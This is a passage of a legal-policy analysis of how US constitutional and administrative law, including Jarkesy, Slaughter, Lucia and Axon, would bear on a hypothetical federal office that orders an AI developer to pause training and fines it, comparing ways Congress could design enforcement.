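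Judge Jacques Wiener dissented in part. He thought *Collins* required the employers to show that the board members' protections from removal had harmed them, and that his colleagues had put the Fifth Circuit in conflict with the Second, Sixth and Tenth Circuits. His example of sufficient proof, according to Littler's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Injunction Because NLRB Structure Likely Unconstitutional*, was evidence that the President had wanted to dismiss an official but held back because of the protection.

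That test may be easier to meet in AI cases than in other cases. A President who opposes AI rules might say publicly that he would fire the ALJ handling a developer's case if the law let him. The developer could then point to a concrete link between the ALJ's removal protection and its own case, even in the Sixth or Tenth Circuit.

On 3 December 2025, the Third Circuit added another disagreement, this time with the Fifth Circuit over whether the Norris-LaGuardia Act protects the NLRB from injunctions against its hearings. The NLRB had called Spring Creek, a nursing home, to a hearing before an ALJ, and a New Jersey judge refused to stop it. Proskauer's *No Injunction for You* reports that the judge had found no irreparable harm. The hearing went ahead. On appeal, the Third Circuit relied instead on the act, a 1932 law that bars most federal injunctions in cases growing out of labour disputes.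 The Fifth Circuit had held that the act did not protect the NLRB in this way. The disagreement does not affect AI cases, because a dispute over a capability finding is not a labour dispute. But because the Third Circuit relied on the act, it has not yet decided the question about harm.

*SpaceX* remains the leading decision for companies, though SpaceX no longer needs the injunction. The NLRB dismissed its complaint on 9 February 2026, according to Amundsen Davis' *Can Employers Block NLRB Proceedings?*, after another federal body, the National Mediation Board, claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the President's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, not what a company must show to halt a hearing, so the split on harm remains.

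### What an injunction would be worth to the developer

The *Leachco* reasoning makes it harder for a developer outside the Fifth Circuit to get an injunction. A removal claim gets into district court easily under *Axon*, but the Tenth Circuit does not treat a separation-of-powers violation as irreparable harm by itself. It does treat violations of certain individual rights that way. A jury or due process claim might therefore be a better basis for an injunction, but a district court may refuse to hear those claims early.

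A developer that wins its removal claim may still gain little. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Supreme Court struck out the removal protection and let the board carry on. In *SpaceX*, the Fifth Circuit left for later whether to do the same. If a court struck out the removal protection for Commerce's ALJs, the developer would face the same hearing before an ALJ whom the administration could dismiss more easily. That would help only a developer the administration favoured.

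Leachco and SpaceX also faced only charges, whereas the developer in the example is already under an order to stop training. An injunction against the ALJ's hearing would leave that order in place and halt the process in which the developer could get it reversed. To lift the order, the developer would need to show that the office lacked the power to issue it. The ALJ's removal protection doesn't show that, because the ALJ did not issue the order.

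The value of an injunction to the developer therefore depends on whether it has obeyed the pause. If it has stopped training, freezing the hearing prolongs its losses. If it hasn't, the injunction delays the office's case for the $40 million fine, possibly until the model is obsolete. Congress could reduce that advantage by letting the office ask a district court to enforce a pause directly, so that a dispute about the ALJ's job security would not delay the safety part of the case.

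## Who may sit in judgment: appointment, removal and delegation

In the example regime, a developer that gets its structural challenge into court could argue that the wrong official appointed the Commerce ALJ, that the President has too little or too much control over the ALJ, and that Congress delegated choices it should have made itself. Careful drafting can avoid most of the appointment and delegation problems. Removal problems are harder to avoid, because Congress has usually made expert boards independent by limiting the President's power to dismiss their members, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court largely ended that practice.

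### Appointing a panel of experts

The Appointments Clause of Article II covers two kinds of officers but not ordinary employees. The President nominates "principal" officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a principal officer.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an ALJ had fined Raymond Lucia $300,000 and barred him for life from the investment business for misleading people about a retirement strategy. SEC staff, not the commissioners, had picked the ALJ. The Supreme Court held that the SEC's ALJs are officers, whom staff may not appoint, because they hold a continuing post and exercise significant authority: they take testimony, rule on evidence and issue decisions that become final if the commissioners decline to review them. Lucia was therefore entitled to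 a new hearing before a different ALJ, even if the original one had since been properly appointed.

If the director of the Commerce office recruited three computer scientists to a standing panel that rules on capabilities, they would probably be officers, whom the director could not appoint. If a developer objected to the appointments in time, the office would have to start again with other experts, and few people are qualified to judge whether a model can automate AI research. The Secretary of Commerce can prevent this by signing the appointments.

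Experts the office hires to test a single model are probably not officers. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants was not an officer because his duties were only occasional.

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a case involving the Commerce Department, limits how much power such a panel can have. The Secretary of Commerce appoints more than 200 patent judges, who sit in panels of three and can cancel patents. One panel cancelled a patent belonging to Arthrex, a maker of surgical devices, and no superior in the executive branch could review the decision. The Court held, 5–4, that only a properly appointed principal officer may make a final decision that binds the executive branch in such a case. It kept the panels but gave the director of the Patent Office, whom the Senate confirms, the power to review their rulings.

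In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court applied similar reasoning to a panel of volunteer medical experts. The panel recommends preventive treatments that most health insurers must cover without charge. The Court held that its members are inferior officers because the Health Secretary can dismiss them at will and review their recommendations before they bind insurers. The majority did not think the Secretary's supervision was ruled out by the statute calling the panel "independent".

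The example regime meets this requirement because the Secretary of Commerce can reverse the ALJ. The FRONTIER Act also meets it, because the Secretary issues the emergency orders. The drawback is that a political appointee can overrule the experts. Judicial review would offer some protection, since under *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951) courts weigh the ALJ's contrary findings when deciding whether substantial evidence supports the agency. A Secretary who rejected a panel's unanimous reading of the test results would need good reasons.

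### Removal protections before *Slaughter*

Some ALJs answer to officials who also have removal protection. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned the board that regulates auditors. The SEC could dismiss board members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held, 5–4, that these two layers of protection left the President unable to hold anyone responsible for the board's work. In a footnote, it left open whether its holding applied to ALJs, noting that many decide cases instead of enforcing laws or making policy, and that some only make recommendations.

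In its 2022 *Jarkesy* ruling, the Fifth Circuit held that the removal protections for SEC ALJs were unconstitutional. The SEC could dismiss an ALJ only if the Merit Systems Protection Board found good cause, and the President could dismiss the board's members only for cause too. The majority thought ALJs did enough to carry out the securities laws that the President needed more control over them. Judge Davis, in dissent, relied on the distinction between judging and policymaking in the *Free Enterprise Fund* footnote. The Ninth Circuit had relied on a similar distinction in *Decker Coal v. Pehringer* (2021) when it upheld protections for Labor Department ALJs who decide miners' claims for black lung benefits.

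In February 2025 the Justice Department sided with the Fifth Circuit and told Congress that it would no longer defend ALJs' multiple layers of removal protection. As a result, the government now often doesn't contest companies' challenges to those protections.

In *Walmart v. King* (2024), a federal judge in Georgia ruled for Walmart in its challenge to the Justice Department ALJs who hear cases about employers' immigration paperwork. The Eleventh Circuit appears to have reversed that ruling in 2025, but it decided the case before *Slaughter*, so a court might now see the question differently.

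### What *Slaughter* decided

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

She relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, who died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. The Court reasoned that the FTC did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and exercised no executive power. Congress then modeled dozens of agencies on the FTC.

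On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter*, with six justices in the majority. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency enforcing a law against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Article II gives that power to the President, so he must be able to dismiss the people who use it for him. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

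Roberts pointed to three powers that made the FTC an easy case. It writes rules with the force of law, enforces laws through in-house cases, and sues companies in federal court. In the in-house cases, he noted, the FTC can require a private party to obey an order, with money penalties for refusal, before the dispute reaches a court. The Commerce office in the example has the same power over a developer it has told to stop training.

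Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had left the limits of its rule unexplained. She also objected that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years and might never have given commissions so much power without their independence. Roberts replied that independent agencies are insulated from the President but not from politics, and often become more subservient to Congress. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but shared part of Sotomayor's concern, writing that the agencies keep their delegated powers to make law and judge disputes and that the President now controls those powers as well.

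### Could an AI board still be independent?

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot let an AI safety commission issue binding findings against developers if the President may dismiss its members only for cause. A capability finding that triggers reporting and security duties enforces a law against a private party. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the decision as likely to cover all commission-style agencies that exercise executive power.

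The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. The President had tried to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook over allegedly false statements on mortgage agreements. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court voted 5–4 to let her stay while her lawsuit continued, because she had not received an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. The majority also defended her removal protection. It reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated independently of the President because the founders feared political manipulation of money.

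AI regulation has no comparable history. Congress also could not safely rely on the Federal Reserve's independence by having it administer the AI threshold. Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent what happens when Congress adds functions beyond the historical ones, and the majority did not answer.

Congress has a better chance of limiting the President's power to dismiss a board's members if the board only tests models and publishes the results. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. Five justices joined that part of the opinion, and Justice Thomas did not. Some risk remains, because Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the bodies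 whose status the ruling might change.

The board's report must not decide the matter by itself. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law under which the Comptroller General, whom only Congress can remove, calculated spending cuts that the President then had to order. The Court held that the Comptroller General was executing the law, even though his work took the form of a report. If an AI statute imposed duties on a developer as soon as an independent board reported that its model had crossed the threshold, the board would be in much the same position.

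Commerce could instead read the report and decide for itself. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) argues that Congress may protect members of an advisory group from removal if the group's conclusions do not serve "as a practical matter" as the agency's definitive decisions. Samuel Estreicher, the law professor who wrote it, filed a brief supporting Slaughter. He concedes that an advisory role may give less assurance of independence and may not attract good people. If Commerce adopted every report unchanged, a developer could argue that the board was making the decisions.

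The table sets out the likely rules for a standing panel of AI experts. No court has ruled on one, so these are inferences.

| What the panel does | Who must appoint its members | May Congress limit their dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests models and publishes results, while Commerce decides for itself | The clause probably does not apply if the panel has no significant authority | Probably |
| Makes findings that the Secretary can reverse | The Secretary, the President or a court, as Congress chooses | Unsettled |
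| Makes final, binding findings | The President, with the Senate's consent | Almost certainly not |

Voting rules are among Congress's remaining options, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose a five-member AI commission with three members from the President's party needed four votes for a capability finding. At least one member from the other party would have to agree, which would protect developers from politically motivated findings. But the President could dismiss the minority members, as he did at the FTC, which had only two commissioners left by June 2026. The AI commission would then have too few members to make any findings, so a President who opposed AI regulation could use the rule to shut it down.

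### ALJs after *Slaughter*

The majority did not discuss whether Congress may protect inferior officers, a category that includes many ALJs, from removal. The strongest precedent for such protection is *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which held that Congress may restrict the dismissal of an inferior officer appointed by a department head. Sotomayor pointed out that the majority's logic gives little reason to stop at principal officers. Roberts had quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the President, and the government did not deny at argument that its reasoning extended below principal officers.

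A case about immigration judges may settle whether administrative law judges (ALJs) can keep their protections against removal. The administration dismissed immigration judges Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch in February 2025. The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the dismissals in March 2026, ruling that civil service protections could not limit the President's authority over them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*, the board reasoned that immigration judges exercise independent judgment and that their rulings become final if nobody appeals. The same is true of many ALJs, and a lawyer quoted in the article expects the decision to apply to all of them.

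The two judges appealed to the Federal Circuit, which agreed to have all its judges hear the case from the outset. CBS News reported in August that argument was due in the autumn and that the case was likely to reach the Supreme Court (*Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*). The Association of Administrative Law Judges (2026) filed a brief supporting the two judges. Members of Congress argue in another brief, published by Senator Van Hollen's office, that *Slaughter* concerned principal officers and does not control the case.

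Lower courts have turned against ALJs' job protections. In *SpaceX*, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Fifth Circuit objected to the two layers of job protection for the National Labor Relations Board's ALJs. A federal district court in Washington, D.C., held those protections unconstitutional in *VHS Acquisition v. NLRB*. CBIA's *Court Finds Administrative Law Judge Job Protections Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests that the ruling, if it stands, puts every executive branch ALJ's tenure in question.

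*Slaughter* could help a Commerce ALJ, though. The President can already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will. If he can also dismiss the members of the Merit Systems Protection Board at will, which *Slaughter* makes likely, only the ALJ's own protection is left and the two-layer objection from *Free Enterprise Fund* would no longer apply. The developer would have to persuade a court that even one layer is too many, despite *Perkins*. The Federal Circuit's ruling on the immigration judges would then matter more to the developer's case than the Fifth Circuit's in *SpaceX*.

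Winning that argument might not end the agency's case. Two federal judges in Texas disagreed on this point in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Texas Court Clash*. In *Aunt Bertha v. NLRB*, brought by the company that operates Findhelp, Judge Pittman ruled in May that he could not strike out the unlawful removal protections, because they came from the combined effect of several statutes and fixing them would amount to writing new law. He permanently stopped the labour board's case. In *Aimbridge v. NLRB*, decided after *Slaughter*, Judge Mazzant declared the ALJs removable at will and let the case continue. He noted that the board's hearing examiners had no removal protection before the APA.

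*Aimbridge* fits better with the Supreme Court's practice of striking down the removal protection and leaving the agency in place. Congress could settle the question for an AI office by stating in the statute that its ALJs keep their powers if a court strikes down their removal protection.

Congress might prefer to copy the Tax Court. Its judges serve 15-year terms, and the President can dismiss them only for stated causes. Roberts left open whether such protections are valid for judges of courts outside Article III, including the Court of Federal Claims. Sotomayor welcomed that reservation but asked what could justify it, since the majority treats agency adjudication as executive power.

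Estreicher would allow removal protection for agencies that only decide cases. These agencies could not write rules or assess binding penalties, and their orders would take effect only when a court enforced them. An AI tribunal built this way would resemble the FCC's non-binding procedure more than the Tax Court. Even if the tribunal were independent, a punitive fine for crossing an AI threshold might still require a jury, unlike the tax disputes that the Tax Court decides, which belong to a historic category of public rights.

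### When the President can dismiss the judge

If the ALJ and the Secretary both serve at the President's pleasure, the developer can instead object that they are not impartial. Gorsuch described the result of *Slaughter* this way: "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white." He worried about a business that is out of favour with the President's party and faces several agencies at once.

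The leading case on agency bias, *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), is not much help to the developer. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Wisconsin's medical board could both investigate a doctor and judge him, because combining the two roles does not by itself violate due process. Courts presume that officials are honest, and a challenger must show that the risk of bias or prejudgment is intolerably high. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce would issue a provisional order and then rule on it after a hearing, which *Withrow* suggests is lawful on its face.

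The developer would reply that the Wisconsin board did not have a superior with a political stake in the result. The Court took this danger seriously in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). It inferred removal protection for members of a commission that decided wartime compensation claims, even though the statute was silent, reasoning that Congress could not have wanted them to work under threat of dismissal. But *Wiener* interpreted a statute and relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. Courts are unlikely to adopt a rule that adjudicators must have job protection, because it would also bar cabinet secretaries from deciding cases, as they have long done.

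Evidence of interference in a particular case is much stronger. In *Utica Packing Co. v. Lyng* (1986), an Agriculture Department official who decided appeals ruled in favour of a meat packer. Senior officials disliked the decision and gave the case to a replacement, who reversed it. The Sixth Circuit held that this violated due process. A developer could make a similar claim if the Commerce ALJ found that its model could not automate AI research, the President dismissed the ALJ, and a successor found the opposite. Pressure is harder to prove without a dismissal, because an ALJ who expects to lose the job over an unpopular ruling may never make one.

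The office can reduce the problem by making its finding work like a charge instead of a judgment. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), a restaurant company argued that the Labor Department officials who assessed child labour fines had a financial incentive, because the fines reimbursed the department's enforcement costs. The Court held that strict neutrality did not apply to these officials. They were closer to prosecutors than judges, since an employer could have an ALJ decide the whole matter afresh. If a developer could contest a capability finding from scratch before a jury, the official who issued it would also resemble a prosecutor. That reasoning does not extend to an immediate order to pause training, which binds the developer before anyone neutral has heard the case.

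### Letting the agency choose its court

Most delegation objections to an AI law concern how much Congress leaves to the agency. In its 2022 *Jarkesy* decision, the Fifth Circuit focused on one choice Congress had left to the SEC, whether to bring a case in-house or in a district court. The majority treated that choice as legislative power, which Congress may delegate only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Judge Davis, dissenting, objected that the SEC was exercising a prosecutor's discretion. In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), the Supreme Court had let prosecutors choose between two criminal statutes with different maximum sentences for the same conduct.

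Davis's argument is persuasive, because a prosecutor's choice in *Batchelder* could add years to a sentence. But the Supreme Court did not decide the question in *Jarkesy*, and the 2022 ruling still matters in the Fifth Circuit. Congress could easily satisfy that ruling in an AI statute by sending fines above $1 million to a district court and leaving smaller ones to the ALJ, or by letting the developer choose. Under the Fair Housing Act, a landlord charged with discrimination can already move the case from an agency's ALJ to a federal court.

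### Private verifiers

Congress may want private experts to test models, since a government office might struggle to hire enough of them. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how an agency may use private parties' work. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the companies' contributions. An advocacy group argued that Congress had delegated too much power to the FCC, and that the FCC had delegated too much to the non-profit.

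The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, 6–3. Congress had said whom the fund should help and that its money should be "sufficient" for that purpose, which limited how much the FCC could collect. An instruction to identify models that can automate AI research, with a stated purpose of preventing specified harms, would almost certainly meet that standard. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. In *Slaughter* he again argued for stricter limits, now that the President controls the powers Congress gives to independent agencies, but nobody joined that opinion.

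The non-profit's role was lawful because it worked under the FCC, which kept the power to decide. The Court has long applied this principle. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a public commission approved them. In *Alpine*, the D.C. Circuit applied the same principle to FINRA's expulsion order.

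FRONTIER's verification organisations would probably be lawful as the bill describes them, because a bad assessment does not itself create liability. If Congress went further and let Commerce adopt a verifier's report as its capability finding, Commerce would need the power to reject or change the report, and should use that power before the developer has any new duties. A clause that made every report final if Commerce did nothing for 30 days would be riskier. The FCC's rules let the non-profit's estimates take effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days, but those estimates cover a whole industry. A capability finding is a judgment about one company, and a court would probably expect an official to have looked at the evidence.

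Conflicts of interest would make the arrangement more vulnerable. A verifier that also consults for a rival laboratory has something to gain from a finding against the developer, which was part of the problem in *Carter Coal*. A verifier that the developer hires has the opposite incentive, and although the developer would not complain, the office could not safely rely on the report.

Congress could not avoid *Slaughter* by using private verifiers either. If a verifier's finding bound developers without review, a body that the President did not appoint and could not dismiss would be carrying out federal law. Public control over the final decision therefore matters for removal as well as delegation. In practice, that control depends on whether Commerce employs enough people who can tell when a verifier has misread a test.

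## Ways to write the law, compared on one example

No matter who tests the models, Congress must decide who has the final say on what a model can do and when a developer must pay a penalty. In the example regime, the Commerce Department decides both. It finds that a model can automate AI research, orders the developer to stop training, and fines it $40 million for violating the order for 40 days. The table compares how five designs for the law would handle this dispute. No court has applied any of them to a finding about AI capabilities, so every entry is an inference from other industries.

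| Design | Who decides what the model can do | When the developer owes money | Main objections left | What the developer gains by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office decides and collects | An ALJ, then the Secretary of Commerce | When the Secretary's order takes effect, unless a court postpones it | Jury, Article III, the ALJ's job protection | A chance that a court cancels the fine too late for a new case |
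| The office proposes a fine and a jury decides | A jury, if crossing the threshold is part of the offence | After a court judgment | Fair notice | Up to five years without interest, and perhaps no suit at all |
| The office orders a pause and a court fines | The office for the pause, and a jury for the fine if the statute allows it | After a court judgment | Article III and due process objections to the pause | Nothing if it has stopped training, and more training time if it has not |
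| The developer chooses the forum | An ALJ or a jury | After the Secretary's order or a court judgment | Whether the choice was free | Time, if it picks the slower forum |
| Duties come with a licence, contract or grant | The body that gives the benefit | Probably never, as the benefit simply stops | Whether the developer could refuse the deal | Nothing, because it goes without the benefit meanwhile |

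### The office decides and collects

Under this approach, the agency decides the case in-house, as the SEC did with Jarkesy. The developer argues to an administrative law judge that its model is bad at choosing experiments. The judge rules against the developer, the Secretary rejects its appeal, and it owes $40 million.

If a court later holds that the developer should have had a jury, the office may be unable to bring a new case. Under 28 U.S.C. § 2462, the government generally has five years from a violation to begin a case for a civil penalty. By the time the Supreme Court ruled for Jarkesy, a new suit over his conduct would probably have been years too late. Each appeal therefore helps a developer with a good jury argument by using up that time, unless Congress pauses the deadline while the in-house case continues.

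The office would also need permission to sue, which the Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could write into the statute. Since *Intuit*, letting the office choose between an in-house ruling and district court from the start could weaken the in-house route. Congress could reduce that risk with a clause that lets the office sue in district court only if judges strike down the in-house fine.

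### The office proposes and a jury decides

If Congress copied the FCC's procedure, the office would issue a $40 million order, but nobody would have to pay it until a jury had decided the facts afresh. Congress would also have to make crossing the threshold part of the offence, because otherwise the jury would decide only whether training had continued.

Under this design, the developer loses the least money by continuing to train and waiting to be sued. Suppose it sees an even chance that the Justice Department will sue, and an even chance that a jury would then side with the government. Its expected fine is $10 million, or $250,000 for each day of training. If a pause again costs it $2 million a day, obeying for 40 days would cost $80 million, which is more than the $40 million fine it would owe if it were certain to lose. The daily fine has to exceed the daily cost of a pause before the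 choice between an ALJ and a jury makes much difference to deterrence.

Congress could give the government one year to sue instead of five. It could also let the court add interest from the date of the violation. In *FCC v. AT&T*, the Supreme Court relied partly on the absence of interest on unpaid FCC orders. Interest that a court awards after a verdict should be compatible with that reasoning because it would not make the agency's order binding, but no court has ruled on this.

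### The office orders a pause and a court fines

The office could still make findings and order pauses but not impose monetary penalties. The government would sue in district court from the start to punish the 40 days of training. The FRONTIER Act works this way, although it stops the court from re-examining the Secretary's final emergency orders.

The government could ask for an injunction in the same suit. A developer that ignores an injunction is in contempt, and the judge can set fines that grow until the developer obeys. These fines would do more to stop a training run than a fixed penalty smaller than the cost of pausing.

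Uyeda and Marinaro similarly want the SEC to divide its cases by remedy. The agency would keep cease-and-desist orders and registration decisions in-house. If it sought a contested fine there, it would seek no more than the maximum for one violation of the lowest grade, which was $118,225 for a company in 2025. In the example, that sum covers less than three hours of training.

One concern is that fines multiply quickly when an agency counts each breach separately. A broker that failed to keep 9,500 of its employees' text messages could face $1.1 billion in fines, even at the lowest penalty tier. An AI office that treated every unapproved copy of a model's weights as a separate breach could reach similar totals.

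Treating fines differently from other orders works less well for AI. Uyeda and Marinaro reason that a cease-and-desist order, unlike a fine, does not let the executive seize property without an independent judge. But at $2 million a day, a 45-day pause would cost the developer more than twice the fine. A statute that sent fines to court and left pauses to the office would therefore give the developer stronger procedural protection against the smaller loss. Congress could fix this by letting a district judge decide the facts behind a pause afresh within a few weeks.

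### The developer chooses the forum

Congress could let the developer decide whether to stay with the ALJ or move the case to a district court. Soon after *Jarkesy*, a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation urged Congress to offer this choice in agency cases generally. At least two bills in the 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027, would do so.

Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Seventh Amendment Restoration Act (H.R. 432) on 15 January 2025. According to BillTrack50 (2025), the bill would amend the APA so that a party could move a case from any agency's ALJ to a district court. Her office's *Hageman Introduces Legislation to Protect Americans’ Right to Civil Proceedings* (2025) presents it as a way to apply *Jarkesy* across the government.

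The bill would go further than *Jarkesy*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that supports the bill, says it would also cover licensing and registration disputes, wage garnishments and orders to surrender profits (*Legislation would restore the full power of the Seventh Amendment*). Only disputes of the common-law kind would get a jury, and a judge would decide the rest, probably including a pause order.

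If H.R. 432 became law, the developer in the example could take its case away from the Commerce ALJ, whatever the AI statute said. H.R. 432 might not help a developer under FRONTIER, because H.R. 432's official title refers to cases before an ALJ, and FRONTIER lets the Secretary appoint a hearing officer who is not an ALJ.

Senator Mike Lee of Utah and four other Republicans introduced a narrower bill on 15 June 2026, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Lee Introduces Legislation to End Forced Administrative Litigation* (2026). The Free to Exit Administrative Tribunals Act covers only the Interior Department and would give a company 60 days to take a penalty or permit dispute to a district court. The committee's *Free to Exit Administrative Tribunals Act (FEAT)* (2026) argues that companies now wait two years or more for Interior's judges before they can reach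 a court. It also claims that *Jarkesy* made most in-house fines above $20 unconstitutional, which overstates the ruling. Agencies have since won cases on hazardous paint, nursing homes and banking.

The bill says that the district court shall "review" the case *de novo* (U.S. Senate's *Free to Exit Administrative Tribunals Act*). A court might read that as permission to decide from the agency's file. An AI statute should instead use the FCC law's phrase, "trial de novo". wtfvote.us' *A bill to expedite resolution of certain administrative proceedings* (2026) lists no action on the Lee bill, S. 4787, after its referral to committee. BillTrack50 shows H.R. 432 at the same stage. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

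The sponsors want to weaken in-house tribunals, but supporters of a strong AI office could use the same idea, because a developer that agrees to an ALJ has little ground to object later. The Congressional Research Service finds some support for this in *AT&T*, where the Court accepted a choice between an appeal without a jury and a possible jury trial. The support is limited because the FCC's orders were not binding, and an ALJ's ruling would bind a developer that chose to stay.

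An older, closer precedent is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986). A customer had insisted that the agency decide his broker's claim against him, then disputed its power to do so after he lost. The Supreme Court held that he had given up his personal right to a court. It added that Article III also protects the courts as an institution, a protection no party can waive, but found that the agency's limited role did not threaten them. An AI office that decided a narrow class of cases with the developers' consent would have a good argument under *Schor*.

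Congress would have to say what happens if the developer does nothing for 60 days. Treating silence as consent is defensible, because a party that fails to demand a jury in time already waives one under Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Requiring an express choice in writing would be safer.

A developer would choose the forum partly for its speed, preferring the faster route if it had stopped training and the slower one if it was still training. A 60-day window would outlast the 40-day violation in the example. Congress could shorten the window and keep the pause in force while the case is pending.

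### Conditions on a licence, contract or grant

Suppose the government gives the developer $40 million worth of time on a national laboratory's supercomputers. In return, the developer agrees to stop training if the office finds that its model has crossed the threshold. The office makes that finding, the developer keeps training, and the office ends the grant. Nobody owes a fine, and the developer goes without the computer time while any dispute over the decision is resolved.

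Courts have been fairly tolerant of such arrangements, as they were with the Medicare rules in *Sligo Creek*. Demanding repayment for computing time the developer had already used would be riskier, because the office would be seeking money under an agreement, much as the Labor Department did in *Sun Valley*.

Under the Contract Disputes Act, a contracting officer makes the first decision in a dispute over a federal contract. The company can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, neither of which uses a jury. But courts do not enforce a contract clause that sets damages purely to punish. A charge of $1 million a day would have to be a reasonable estimate of the government's loss from the breach, and that loss is hard to estimate when the model has not harmed anyone.

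A condition also has limited reach. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the funded programme. That was a free-speech case, but a developer could still cite it if a grant for one model let the office pause others that the developer trained on its own computers. The design therefore works best for models the government helps to build, but the office probably worries more about the rest. A licence to train would cover all models, but a developer could not refuse it without giving up its business.

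### How long the cases took

Supporters of in-house decisions often point to their speed. The cases that produced the current law were slow in both places.

| Case | Start | Agency's decision | Supreme Court's decision | Total | What the Court left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jarkesy* | SEC charges, 2013 | ALJ 2014, commissioners 2020 | June 2024 | About 11 years | Whether a jury would have found fraud |
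| *Axon* | FTC complaint, January 2020 | None | April 2023 | Just over 3 years | Whether the FTC's structure or Axon's purchase was unlawful |
| *FCC v. AT&T* | Notices, February 2020 | April 2024 | June 2026 | Over 6 years | Whether the carriers could get their money back |
| *Sun Valley* | 2015 growing season | ALJ 2019 | Probably by the end of June 2027 | Almost 12 years | Not yet known |

The *Sun Valley* dates come from Townhall's *The Prosecutor Shouldn't Also Wear the Robe* (2026), an opinion column that favours the farm. The total starts from the season rather than from the department's charges, so it is a little too long.

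The agencies cause much of the delay. The SEC took seven years to decide Jarkesy's case, six of them after its ALJ had ruled. The FCC took more than four years to turn its notices into orders, although it held no trial-like hearing. These cases are extreme, because most enforcement cases settle and each of these raised a constitutional question that reached the Supreme Court. But the first AI developer to fight a capability finding would also raise constitutional questions, so its case could easily take as long.

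Models change much faster. METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a slower estimate, a doubling every 4.2 months. METR warned the same month that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models beyond about 16 hours, so the newest readings are uncertain.

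At one doubling every 4.2 months, the length would grow about 600-fold in the 39 months between the FTC's complaint against Axon and the Supreme Court's ruling. At half that pace it would grow 25-fold. Nobody can safely extend the trend that far, but at either rate the disputed model would be far behind the newest ones by the end of even the shortest of these cases. Jurors might struggle to see why anyone had thought it dangerous, and the judge would have to tell them to apply the threshold in force when the developer trained the model.

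A fine can still punish past conduct and deter other developers after this delay. A pause is useful only if it comes quickly, so a statute that lets the fine take years has to require a decision on the pause within weeks.

### Who sues for the government

A jury trial needs a government lawyer to file the case, and the Justice Department might decline to. According to the Congressional Research Service, some commentators expect the department's extra work to be small. It probably would be for an AI office with one or two cases a year, so the department is more likely to decline over a policy disagreement than for lack of money.

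Congress could give the office independent litigating authority, which would let its own lawyers sue. The FTC has a limited form of this authority under 15 U.S.C. § 56. It must generally offer a civil penalty case to the Attorney General, but may file the case itself if the Attorney General has not filed within 45 days. The same clause in an AI law would stop the Justice Department from leaving a fine uncollected by failing to act.

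It would not stop a President who controls the office itself. Only a plaintiff outside the executive branch could sue against his wishes, and FRONTIER lets some state attorneys general bring their own cases.

### The case for agencies

Uyeda and Marinaro argue that ALJs can develop expertise because they see the same kind of case repeatedly, whereas federal judges hear all kinds of cases. Their own account weakens this argument, because the SEC historically chose ALJs from a general list of candidates who often had no background in securities law. Most of the agency's expertise was on the prosecution's side. In fiscal year 2023, the enforcement division had 1,512 positions, while the ALJ office had seven full-time staff.

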